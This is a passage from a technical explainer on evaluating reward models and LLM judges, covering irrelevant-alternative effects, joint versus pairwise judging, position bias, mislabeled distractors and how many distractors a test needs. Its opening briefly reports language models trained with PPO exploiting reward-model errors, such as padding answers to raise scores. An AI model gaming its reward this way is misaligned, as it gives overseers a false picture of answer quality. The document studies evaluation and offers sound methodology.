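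Success at best-of-N doesn't guarantee success in training either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three types of reward model performed about equally well at best-of-N, but language models trained with PPO against two of them soon got worse because they learned to exploit the reward models' errors. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a language model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to exploit one such error by writing longer answers to raise its scores, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter version kept its answers at a much steadier length.

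## Does a judge that reads all the candidates together do the same task?

Unlike a scorer that rates each answer alone, a judge that reads all the candidates in one prompt has no fixed score for each answer. On the pencil question, its preference between 39 and 48 may change when someone adds 37 to the list or reorders the answers.

When each answer has a fixed score, the highest-scoring answer wins whether we compare the candidates in a single list, in a knockout or in a full set of pairs. With a judge, the same candidates can produce different winners depending on which procedure we use.

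### Two similar answers and a different one

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. For any sets S and T that both contain options x and y,

$$\frac{P(x\mid S)}{P(y\mid S)}=\frac{P(x\mid T)}{P(y\mid T)}.$$

The Bradley-Terry formula and its extension to longer lists have this property, because they make each option's probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$.

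People's choices often violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RLHF and IIA* with three responses, A1, A2 and B, where A1 and A2 are nearly identical. Suppose 60% of people prefer A1 and A2 to B and pick between those two at random, while the other 40% prefer B.

| Choice offered | A1 | A2 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 or B | 60% | – | 40% |
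| A2 or B | – | 60% | 40% |
| All three | 30% | 30% | 40% |

B loses both pairwise votes but wins the three-way vote, although nobody has changed their mind. A reward model would score B higher than A1 by ln(4/3), or 0.29, if it were fitted to the three-way choices, but lower by 0.41 if it were fitted to the pairwise votes.

Xu and colleagues showed the same effect with a small reward model and one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. After training on pairs, the reward model predicted about 70% of choices on new pairs. After training on sets of four, each with one short answer and three informative ones, it predicted fewer than 50%, which is worse than guessing. The three informative answers in each set had split the 70%,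 so each was chosen about 23% of the time, compared with 30% for the short one.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting such choices into pairs, but this doesn't help if annotators name only their favorite. The short answer wins three pairs when it is chosen, one against each informative answer, but loses only one pair when an informative answer is chosen. If it is chosen 30 times out of 100, it wins 90 pairs and loses 70. Full rankings, like those people made for InstructGPT, avoid the problem because they also record that the other two informative answers beat the short one.

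Benchmarks can have the same problem if the "correct" answer is the response people chose as the best of several. Questions with checkable answers don't have this problem, because votes don't determine which answer is correct.

### Adding one more option

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) on Jev, a commercial model that reads a text with a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Most of the texts were short requests, such as messages to a bank. For 647 texts on which both the correct label and its strongest rival had a real chance, they measured the odds between the two, then added a third label.

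Every kind of added label, even an off-topic one that received almost no probability, shifted the odds by more than the normal variation between runs. The typical shift in the two main datasets was a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

Some of these shifts are sensible. When the third label was a paraphrase of the wrong one, the correct label's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while under IIA it would have fallen to 49%. Like the people in the example above, Jev mostly treated the paraphrase as a second version of the same option. Other shifts are harder to defend. With 255 options, most of them off topic, the odds typically shifted by a factor of 2.8, more often against the correct label than for it. Accuracy over all texts fell from 85.3% with two options to 81.4% with 255.

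Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each label. The scores then hardly depended on the other labels, but accuracy was 8.7 points lower on average than when Jev chose from the whole list. With 128 options, it was 69.3% instead of 84.9%. This may not hold for other models or longer labels.

### Counting the calls

The four common ways to choose among N candidates are to have a judge rate each one separately, compare every pair and count wins, compare them in a knockout tournament, or read them all in one prompt. Judges often favor an answer because of its position, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

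| Procedure | Calls | N = 4 | N = 10 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | N | 4 | 10 | 64 |
| All pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 6 | 45 | 2,016 |
| All pairs, both orders | N(N − 1) | 12 | 90 | 4,032 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 3 | 9 | 63 |
| Knockout, both orders | 2(N − 1) | 6 | 18 | 126 |
| One joint prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A test needs fewer pairwise calls than real use does because the evaluator already knows which answer is correct. The evaluator only has to compare that answer with each of the K distractors, which takes N − 1 calls. Someone choosing among new answers doesn't know which one is correct, so they can't limit the comparisons this way.

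The table doesn't account for prompt length. With a 100-token question and 64 candidate answers of 400 tokens each, the judge reads about 26,000 tokens in one joint prompt, 32,000 for separate ratings, 57,000 for a knockout and 1.8 million for all pairs. If the judge writes out its reasoning, every call uses more tokens.

The procedures also differ in how many of the judge's mistakes they can tolerate. Suppose a judge has an independent 90% chance of choosing the correct answer in each comparison and chooses at random between two wrong ones. With 64 candidates, the correct answer beats all 63 others only 0.1% of the time. In a knockout, it has to win six rounds, which happens 53% of the time. If the judge compares all pairs, the correct answer almost always has the most wins, because it can lose several comparisons and still come first. A reward model with fixed scores doesn't benefit in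 this way, because it makes the same mistake each time it compares the same two answers.

### Is joint judging more accurate?

Judges usually choose better between two candidates when they see both together. The *PersEvalBench* judges described earlier improved from 63% to 89%. Landesberg found that a judge choosing between two responses captured 21.1% of the possible improvement over random choice when it rated them separately, and 61.2% when it compared them directly. Ties between separate ratings explain much of the difference. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test of judges on programming tasks, about half of the comparisons based on separate ratings from 1 to 5 ended in ties.

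Reward models rarely give exact ties, so they have less to gain from reading answers together. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained the same base models either to read two answers together or to score each alone. Reading both raised the RewardBench scores of the two larger models from 79.1% to 81.2% and from 72.7% to 78.2%, but lowered the smallest model's score from 65.5% to 53.8%.

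The results with four candidates are more mixed. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, had 13 judges choose the best of four responses to questions about images and videos. Each judge did this in two ways, by comparing all six pairs and by choosing directly from one prompt. These are six of the judges:

| Judge | Images, pairs | Images, direct | Videos, pairs | Videos, direct |
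|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.1% | 87.5% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 72.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 65.0% | 52.1% | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 67.5% | 49.9% | 50.9% |
| R1-Reward | 58.8% | 40.0% | 44.9% | 36.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic | 56.3% | 56.7% | 40.2% | 43.2% |

For ten of the 13 judges, the two image scores were within 5 points of each other, a difference that could be chance with only 240 questions. But InternVL3-78B beats Qwen3-VL-32B by 4 points with pairs and loses by 15 with direct choice, so their ranking depends on the procedure. R1-Reward, a reward model that writes out its reasoning, does much worse with direct choice on both images and videos. This may be because it was designed to compare two responses, although LLaVA-Critic shows no such drop.

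Readers may not be able to tell from a published score which procedure produced it. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues reported each judge's better result from joint prompts or separate ratings, so two judges in the same table may have done different tasks.

### Scoring all the candidates in one pass

Yang and colleagues also built a reward model that reads all the responses in one pass and gives each a score. They trained it with the same loss as InfoNCE, with the best response as the correct one. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% across six benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5 as a judge. The model scored 62.5% on the four-response image test and 50.7% on the video one.

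With four responses, the joint model was up to 3.9 times as fast on videos as scoring each response separately, and about twice as fast on images. A video takes up most of the input, and the joint model processes it only once.

To isolate the effect of joint scoring, Yang and colleagues trained two base models both ways on a smaller dataset. For Molmo2-4B, joint scoring raised the average from 54.0% to 64.8%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it raised the average only from 63.0% to 65.1%, with results 7 to 9 points better on the two four-response tests but 2 to 4 points worse on three sets of image pairs.

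The model reads from left to right, so a response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it. Yang and colleagues shuffled the responses during training to discourage a preference for any position. They tested accuracy with at most four responses, so it's unclear how well the method works with 16 or 64.

### Choosing among 16 solutions

In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) used joint selection for difficult math problems. Their method, GenSelect, shows a language model summaries of up to 16 solutions and asks it to pick the best. In early experiments, comparing solutions worked much better than judging each alone, though the paper gives no figures for this.

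They do report a comparison with majority voting, which returns the most common final answer. With 64 solutions per problem, they ran GenSelect on 64 different subsets of 16 and took the most common answer among its choices. For their 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 70.9% with majority voting and 72.4% with GenSelect on one set of 196 competition problems, a difference of about three problems. On a harder set of 975, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 14.1%, and on two sets of 30 it didn't change.

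The team won the AIMO-2 competition with 34 of 50 problems correct, but it left GenSelect out of its winning entry because of the strict time limit. GenSelect also became unstable with more than 32 solutions, which did not all fit in one prompt.

### Long lists

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave language models lists of 5 to 160 candidates, only one of which was correct. Accuracy fell on every task as the lists grew. Some decline is inevitable with more distractors, so they tried to find out how much came from reading all the candidates together.

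Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered accuracy by at most 8.5 points, and often not at all, so prompt length alone did not explain the decline. Position mattered more. The models chose early candidates too often, and with the same distractors, they were less likely to find the correct answer when it came later in the list.

Lin and colleagues also found that the correct answer's probability fell as the list grew, while the strongest distractor's probability stayed fairly stable. They interpreted this as a loss of confidence in the correct answer. But fixed scores could produce the same pattern, because a longer list tends to include a stronger distractor and the candidates' probabilities must sum to 1.

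Reorganizing the task gives better evidence. With 160 candidates, Llama 3.1 8B gained about 20 points when Lin and colleagues had it choose in stages from small groups, or when they combined its choices over several shuffled orders. A judge that gave each candidate a fixed score would choose the same answer however they grouped or shuffled the list, so the 20-point loss comes from using a single prompt.

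### Order effects

The order of the answers also affects pairwise judgments. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers in both orders to judges from four families of open models. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Judges choosing at random would have changed the winner 50% of the time, so these judges must often have chosen by position.

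Position bias varies widely between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted how often three judges gave contradictory verdicts on the same set of summaries when the order of the summaries changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so 142 times, with only a slight preference for the second summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 908 times, and in 794 of those it chose the second summary in both orders.

A judge's position bias can change direction between tasks, so a bias measured on one task may not hold on another. GPT-4o-mini favored the second answer in *BayesJudge*, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favored the first on 21 of 29 questions.

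Rankings of whole lists show similar problems. In a preliminary test for *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), judges ranked responses by how funny they were. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model put the first response last in 67% of cases, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in 39%.

Shuffling stops position bias from systematically helping or hurting the correct answer, but the bias still lowers accuracy. Suppose a judge chooses correctly on 80% of questions and picks the first answer on the rest. It scores 90% on shuffled pairs and 85% with four candidates. If it has to be right in both orders of a pair, it scores 80%, which is the share of questions it can judge without relying on position. Running every order is practical only for short lists, because four candidates have 24 orders and ten have 3.6 million. Rotating the list so that the correct answer appears once in each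 position takes only N calls for N candidates.

### Judgments that go in circles

A judge that compares pairs can prefer 39 over 48, 48 over 37, and 37 over 39. These judgments are *intransitive*. Fixed scores can't produce such a cycle, because 39 would have to score both above and below 37.

In a knockout between these three answers, two meet first and the winner faces the third. The answer that sits out the first round always wins, so the draw alone decides the result. If we compare every pair and count wins, the three answers tie with one each. If the correct answer must beat every distractor, the question counts as a failure, because 39 loses to 37.

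Earlier research reviewed in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that intransitive judgments are common, especially among weaker judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more of them with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo, they generally became more common as the models being compared got closer in quality. This is a problem for best-of-N, where one model writes all the candidates and many are about equally good.

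*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges ranking pairs were more accurate when they wrote out their reasoning first, but their preferences were also more often intransitive (for example, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A).

### When to use a joint test

To do well on a joint test, a judge has to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but it also has to read a long prompt, keep track of which answer is which and avoid favoring an answer because of its position. A low score doesn't show which of these the judge failed to do. Running the same judge on the same candidates in pairs helps to narrow this down. InternVL3-78B chose the best image response from a full list only 52% of the time, but it scored 65% with pairs, which shows that it could often recognize the best response.

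A joint judge can also use information that a separate scorer doesn't have. If six of ten solutions to the pencil problem reach 39, their agreement is evidence that 39 is right. Most tests include only one correct answer, which removes this clue and can make agreement misleading if several distractors share the same mistake. These tests may therefore underestimate how well a joint judge would choose from real samples, where correct answers often agree.

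A joint test makes sense when the judge will choose from a list in a single prompt, as in GenSelect, or score a group of responses together during reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues' model does. The test lists should be as long as those the judge will see in use, with the responses in shuffled order. If the judge will rate each response alone, the evaluator should test it that way and compare the scores afterwards, since the judge won't need to handle a long list.

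## What if one of the wrong answers is in fact right?

Sometimes a distractor is acceptable even though the test marks it wrong. A scorer that ranks such a *mislabeled distractor* above the labeled answer is counted as wrong even though it made no mistake. Search researchers call these distractors false negatives.

Suppose each distractor has an independent chance e of being acceptable. The chance that a question has at least one is $1-(1-e)^K$. Now take a perfect scorer, which ranks every acceptable answer above every wrong one but orders the acceptable ones at random. The labeled answer is then equally likely to hold any place among the acceptable answers in the pool, so U is spread evenly between 1 − e and 1. Averaging $U^K$ over that range gives

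$$\text{top-1 accuracy} = \frac{1-(1-e)^{K+1}}{(K+1)\,e}.$$

With e at 2%, the results are:

| Distractors (K) | Questions with an acceptable distractor | Perfect scorer, top-1 | Perfect scorer, all-pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 6% | 97% | 99% |
| 9 | 17% | 91% | 99% |
| 99 | 86% | 43% | 99% |

If a fraction e of the distractors are in fact correct, a perfect scorer's expected all-pairs accuracy is 1 − e/2, whatever the number of distractors K. Each mislabeled distractor affects only its own pair, and the scorer still wins half of those pairs on average. In a top-1 test, one mislabeled distractor can make the scorer fail the whole question.

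The loss is greater if the acceptable distractors are better than the labeled answer, because a perfect scorer then ranks all of them above it. Its top-1 accuracy is $(1-e)^K$, where $K$ is the number of distractors and $e$ is the probability that each one is acceptable. If $e$ is 2%, accuracy is 83% with nine distractors and 14% with 99.

The loss is smaller if the errors cluster in a few vague questions. Suppose 20% of the distractors are acceptable on a tenth of the questions, and none are on the rest. The overall share of acceptable distractors is still 2%, but the perfect scorer in the table gets 94.5% with nine distractors and 90.5% with 99.

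### Hard distractors are the likeliest to be right

Choosing the distractors that a scorer rates highest increases the share that are mislabeled, because a good scorer also rates acceptable answers highly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 supposedly wrong answers are acceptable. If a scorer places 15 of them in its top 50 and only those 50 are used as distractors, the mislabeled share rises from 2% to 30%. A perfect scorer would rank all 20 acceptable answers above the wrong ones.

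The best-documented case is MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages and real queries from the Bing search engine. According to *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021), a person looked at about ten passages for each query and picked one that contained an answer, without having to find all of them. As a result, 94% of the development queries have a single labeled passage, and researchers usually treat all the others as wrong.

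In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked the highest-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 of these queries by hand and found that about 70% were relevant. One query was how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, and the second-ranked "wrong" passage answers it by explaining that 0.005 megahertz is 5 kilohertz.

These errors also harmed training. The search model's MRR was 0.333 when it trained on random distractors and fell to 0.260 when Qu and colleagues added hard distractors without filtering them. When they removed the probable errors before training, the MRR rose to 0.364.

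Later studies used language models to check far more passages. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the cheaper GPT-4o-mini review about 25 hard distractors for each of 485,823 MS MARCO training queries. GPT-4o then rechecked only the flagged queries. The paper says that up to 56% of the queries had at least one mislabeled distractor, although the counts in its table give 67%. If the errors were independent, 3% to 4% of the distractors would be mislabeled. The share of affected queries varied widely between datasets and was only about 3% for a set of scientific papers.

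Even harder distractors were judged relevant at a higher rate. In *Rank1*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 whether the passages that a large ranking model placed at the top were relevant. It classified roughly 80% of them as relevant.

Such counts are probably too high, because language models tend to label too many passages relevant. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that a model's "not relevant" labels are fairly reliable, but its "relevant" labels are more often wrong, especially when the passage repeats words from the query. On 670 of the pairs in Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's agreement with people had a kappa of only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

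### Better scorers lose more

Better scorers give high scores to more of the right answers that are mislabeled as wrong, so they lose more points than weaker scorers do. Label errors can therefore change the ranking of scorers as well as lower their results.

Arabzadeh and colleagues showed people the labeled passage and a neural search system's top choice, side by side, for the 5,112 queries where the two differed. People preferred the system's choice 58.6% of the time. The researchers then used people's preferences among several systems' top passages to choose new best answers for 500 queries. A hypothetical system that always ranked the original labeled passage first would have a perfect MRR of 1 on the old labels, but it scored 0.33 on the new ones. The best real system scored 0.58. The system that had led on the old labels fell to seventh of 16.

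On a smaller set of MS MARCO queries with more thorough labels, Weller and colleagues found that relabeling passages reversed the order of two models. Their largest model first scored 66.0 on NDCG at 10, against 77.2 for an older model, RankLLaMA-13B. About 18% of the passages in their model's top ten had no label and so counted as wrong. After they labeled the missing passages and corrected other labels, their model led by 80.1 to 76.9. They did this labeling themselves, which is a reason for some caution.

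The broadest evidence comes from *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which collected the top ten passages from 25 search systems for 3,657 queries, some of them from MS MARCO. The original labels marked 6,976 passages as relevant, and the new check added 29,824 more. These additions made up 6.5% of the top ten for one of the weakest systems and 22.3% for one of the newer ones. With the new labels, 20 of the 25 systems changed rank.

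In a test against expert labels, the method wrongly accepted about 8% of irrelevant passages. At that rate, roughly a quarter of the 29,824 additions would be errors, which still leaves about three times as many new relevant passages as original ones.

### Error rates in reward-model tests

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by comparing the answers of 114 models. On most questions, stronger models agree with the label more often than weaker ones do. When they agree less often, the label is suspect. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted one curve in which an extremely strong model always agrees with the label and another in which it never does. They flagged the question if the second fitted better.

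| Test | Questions flagged |
|---|---|
| GSM8K and MATH, multiple-choice versions | under 1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | under 1% |
| RM-Bench, math | 1–3% |
| RewardBench, chat | 10–13% |
| RM-Bench, code | 10–12% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 7% |
| RewardBench 2, math | 9% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality and focus | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 21% |
| RM-Bench, hardest chat pairs | 32% |

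The flagged questions are suspected errors. GPT-5.4 reviewed the questions and judged 81% of the flagged ones and 3% of the rest to be mislabeled or a matter of taste. The method can also mistake a very good distractor for a right answer. On GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-checked science questions, it flagged six of 165.

Sometimes the answer labeled correct is wrong. One reference response about business etiquette in Japan claims that women are expected to lead meetings. In other cases, both answers are equally good or bad. An RM-Bench question asks whether a function is even, odd or neither, and the "wrong" solution reaches the same correct answer as the right one. For another, "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", both responses refuse to help because violence is wrong.

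If every flagged question in RewardBench 2's factuality section has a mislabeled distractor, then a 10% rate with three distractors per question means that about 3.5% of distractors are mislabeled. With nine distractors from the same source, 27% of the questions would have at least one mislabeled distractor.

However, label errors don't explain most of the low scores on precise instructions. Even if all the flagged labels were wrong, a perfect scorer that disagreed with every one would still get 79%. The leading models that Malik and colleagues list score between 35% and 66%.

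A scorer can also do suspiciously well on bad labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the leaders on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tests, compared with 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the benchmark's data in training or been tuned too closely to such tests by its developers, but they can't tell which from its answers alone.

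Other audits give a wide range of error rates:

- In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs from HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, to be mislabeled. When two other models repeated the audit, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs.
- The developers of *LegalRewardBench* had people recheck 5% of its pairs without seeing the labels, and agreement was about 80%.
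- For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three annotators reviewed 50 RewardBench questions that the study's ten best models most often got wrong. Their majority vote upheld 98% of the labels.

The last result is a reason not to assume that the label is wrong whenever several good models reject it, since those models may share a weakness.

### Ways to catch the errors

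Computer checks work best when the question has one answer that a program can recognize. In the pencil problem, arithmetic rules out every number except 39, and in harder math a proof that the solution is unique does the same. This probably explains the low error rates for GSM8K and MATH. For RewardBench 2's precise instructions, however, a program can check whether a response avoids the letter "u", but not whether a response that breaks the rule is more useful overall.

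When no program can decide whether a distractor is acceptable, evaluators can ask several judges. If two judges each miss 20% of the acceptable distractors, both will miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but 20% if they make the same mistakes. Malik and colleagues used two language models to check the factual questions in RewardBench 2 and dropped about 30% of the questions because the models disagreed. Land and Bikel still flagged 10% of the remaining questions.

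Ban and colleagues used two copies of a Llama model as judges, which started from opposite positions and debated whether each passage was relevant for up to two rounds. People decided the 3.5% of passages on which the judges still disagreed. Accuracy, averaged over relevant and irrelevant passages, was about 95%, compared with 74% for a single judge, which had accepted half of the irrelevant passages.

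Human review gets more expensive as the number of distractors grows. With nine distractors each, 1,000 questions require 9,000 checks. Arabzadeh and colleagues estimated that comparing the top passages from 16 search systems on all 6,980 queries would cost over $34,000, so they judged 500 queries for about $1,000. A cheaper method is to check only the distractors that at least one tested scorer ranks above the labeled answer, since the others can't have counted against any scorer. This misses questions where the labeled answer is wrong but every scorer ranks it first.

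A second scorer can also automatically filter out distractors that might be correct. Qu and colleagues used a slower, more accurate model that reads the question and passage together, and kept as distractors only the passages it confidently rejected. For the kilohertz query, the replacement was the 14th-ranked passage, which was about the speed of computer chips. *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes another approach, which is to choose distractors of moderate difficulty.

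Both methods work better for training than for testing. They remove some wrong answers that should stay in the test, because a filter can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one that it overrates. Other scorers that overrate the same answers will then look better than they should. Filters also miss many labeling errors. When Thakur and colleagues tried six ranking models on financial questions, the best one found only about half of the passages that GPT-4o had identified as mislabeled.

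### Questions with several right answers

An evaluator can count an acceptable distractor as correct instead of removing it. A question then counts as a success if any acceptable answer ranks first, which is also what matters in best-of-N. This raises the chance level, for example to 50% if two of four candidates are acceptable. Thakur and colleagues found that relabeling worked better than deletion in training. One search model's average score on 16 tests was 0.504 with the original labels, 0.502 after they deleted the mislabeled distractors, and 0.518 after they relabeled them as correct.

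The Ties section of RewardBench 2 contains 102 handmade prompts that have several right answers by design, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues score each reward model on whether it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers.

Here are made-up scores from two reward models, which differ only on indigo:

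| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Blue | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Green | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Yellow | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Orange | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Violet | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Indigo | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Pink (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brown (wrong) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gray (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both models meet the first requirement because indigo outscores pink. This test is strict because all 21 correct-wrong pairs must be in the right order, which random guessing would achieve once in 120 tries. Model A also meets the second requirement, since the gap between indigo and pink is 1.2 and the gap between red and indigo is 0.8. Model B fails it because those gaps are 0.3 and 1.7.

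The second requirement matters for reinforcement learning, which favors answers that score above the average. Model A's scores average 2.04, so training would slightly encourage indigo. Model B's scores average 1.95, so training would discourage indigo almost as strongly as pink, even though indigo is correct.

In an ordinary top-1 test, both models would pass if the evaluator labeled only red as correct, but fail if the evaluator labeled only green, because they prefer red and blue. A model with no preference among the seven colors would pass one time in seven.

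Doing well on the rest of RewardBench 2 doesn't guarantee a high Ties score. The Skywork model with the best overall result in Malik and colleagues' list scored 81.2% on Ties, while a Llama-based judge with a lower overall result scored 90.6%.

This format still depends on a complete list of correct answers. For example, many people would call the last color of the rainbow purple. If the list includes violet but the test uses purple as a distractor, the evaluator has mislabeled purple as wrong.

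## With a fixed budget, is it better to add questions or wrong answers?

Questions and wrong answers both cost money to write, check and score. If questions are cheap, an evaluator measuring pairwise accuracy should buy more of them and use only one or two distractors each. Ten or more distractors per question can be worth having when each question is expensive. The best number of distractors also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty.

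### How large a difference can a test detect?

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference between two scorers. Evaluators usually call a measured difference significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in that difference. Two equally good scorers differ by that much only 5% of the time. If the true difference is 2.8 standard errors, the test detects it about 80% of the time, which is the usual target.

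Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions this requires. If the true difference is δ, and the difference between the two scorers' results on a question has variance $\sigma_d^2$, then

$$n = \frac{2.8^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two language models takes 969 questions. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. Extra distractors lower the number of questions needed by reducing $\sigma_d^2$, but only up to a point.

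### Why comparisons that share a question are correlated

All the comparisons on one question use the same correct answer with the same score. If a scorer underrates 39 on the pencil question, 39 is more likely to lose to each distractor, so a second comparison partly repeats the first.

Let V = Var(U) be the variation in difficulty between questions, and let W = E[U(1 − U)] be the average variation within a question, which comes from the choice of distractor. Together they make up the whole variance of a single comparison, p(1 − p). If the evaluator draws distractors independently, two comparisons on the same question have the correlation

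$$\rho = \frac{V}{V+W}.$$

If ρ is the correlation between comparisons on the same question, K comparisons on one question are worth K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) comparisons on separate questions. This number approaches 1/ρ as K grows. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) proves this for a language model that answers the same prompt many times, and the same calculation applies to distractors.

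Suppose p = 0.9 and V = 0.02, which is close to the 0.022 that the normal model predicts. Then W is 0.07 and ρ is 0.22. Three distractors are worth 2.1 separate comparisons, nine are worth 3.2, and no number of distractors is worth more than 4.5.

### The best number of distractors

For a question with a given U, the share of K distractors that the correct answer beats has variance U(1 − U)/K. The average of this over all questions is W/K, and U itself varies by V. An estimate of pairwise accuracy from n questions therefore has variance

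$$\frac{V + W/K}{n}.$$

More questions reduce both parts, but more distractors reduce only the second.

Now suppose each question has a fixed cost C₀ and each distractor costs c. A budget B buys n = B/(C₀ + cK) questions, so the variance becomes

$$\frac{(V+W/K)(C_0+cK)}{B} = \frac{VC_0 + Wc + VcK + WC_0/K}{B}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

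$$K = \sqrt{\frac{C_0\,W}{c\,V}}.$$

The fixed cost C₀ covers finding the question, checking the correct answer and scoring it. If questions and answers are free, only the scoring is left, so C₀ = c and the best K in our example is about 2 (1.9). If a question costs as much as 50 distractors, the best K is about 13. Having people check every distractor raises c, which lowers the best K.

The table shows how much larger the standard error is than with the best K, for the same budget:

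| Distractors (K) | C₀ = c | C₀ = 50c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 69% |
| 2 | 0% | 34% |
| 3 | 2% | 20% |
| 9 | 30% | 1% |
| 13 | 47% | 0% |
| 30 | 105% | 6% |
| 99 | 254% | 39% |

The formula comes from cluster sampling, in which surveyors choose areas and then interview several people in each. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, credit it to a 1977 textbook by William Cochran. In the eight national surveys they examined, adding an area cost the same as 10 to 52 interviews, and people in the same area tended to give similar answers. They write W/V as (1 − ρ)/ρ. For a cost ratio of 50, the optimum in their table is 14 interviews per area if ρ is 0.20 and 12 if it is 0.25.

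Missing the best number by a moderate amount does little harm. In two of the eight surveys, surveyors interviewed more than twice the ideal number of people per area, which raised the standard error by only 9% and 11%.

### Measuring V and W first

An evaluator has to estimate V and W before using the formula. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for coding tests in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, where 16 language models attempted 99 problems five times each. The median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.74, because about 80% of the time a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five. Unlimited attempts would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, compared with 53% for unlimited distractors in our example.

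Evaluators of scorers need to estimate V and W themselves, because distractors are not repeated attempts. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three attempts per problem, and two or three distractors on a sample of questions would serve the same purpose. If û is the share of a question's K distractors that the correct answer beats, then W is the average of û(1 − û)K/(K − 1) across questions, and V is the variance of û across questions minus W/K.

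As a rough guide, the best reward model on Zhou and Li's benchmark picked the correct answer 70% of the time from pairs and 49% of the time from sets of four. If U follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, these figures imply a ρ of about 0.38. The best K would then be 1.3 if C₀ = c and about 9 if C₀ = 50c.

If the budget limits only the number of answers scored, K distractors per question measure pairwise accuracy more precisely than separate pairs only when ρ is below 1/(K + 1). This threshold is 0.25 for three distractors and 0.1 for nine. This reward model's ρ is above 0.25, so separate pairs would have been more precise than three distractors per question.

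A judge that compares two answers at a time doesn't score the correct answer separately, so if the questions are free, C₀ can be zero, in which case one distractor per question is best. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for language models, one response per prompt, as do Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe.

Someone evaluating scorers who has run out of questions to add can spend the remaining budget on distractors. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) took a similar approach with prompt wordings. It reports that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance on MMLU, so its method added questions until it had used all 200 available, and only then varied the prompt's wording.

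This analysis assumes that the questions represent a larger population. If the evaluator cares only about these questions, V no longer contributes error and the variance is W/(nK). Adding a distractor to an existing question is then as useful as using it on a new question.

### Comparing two strong scorers

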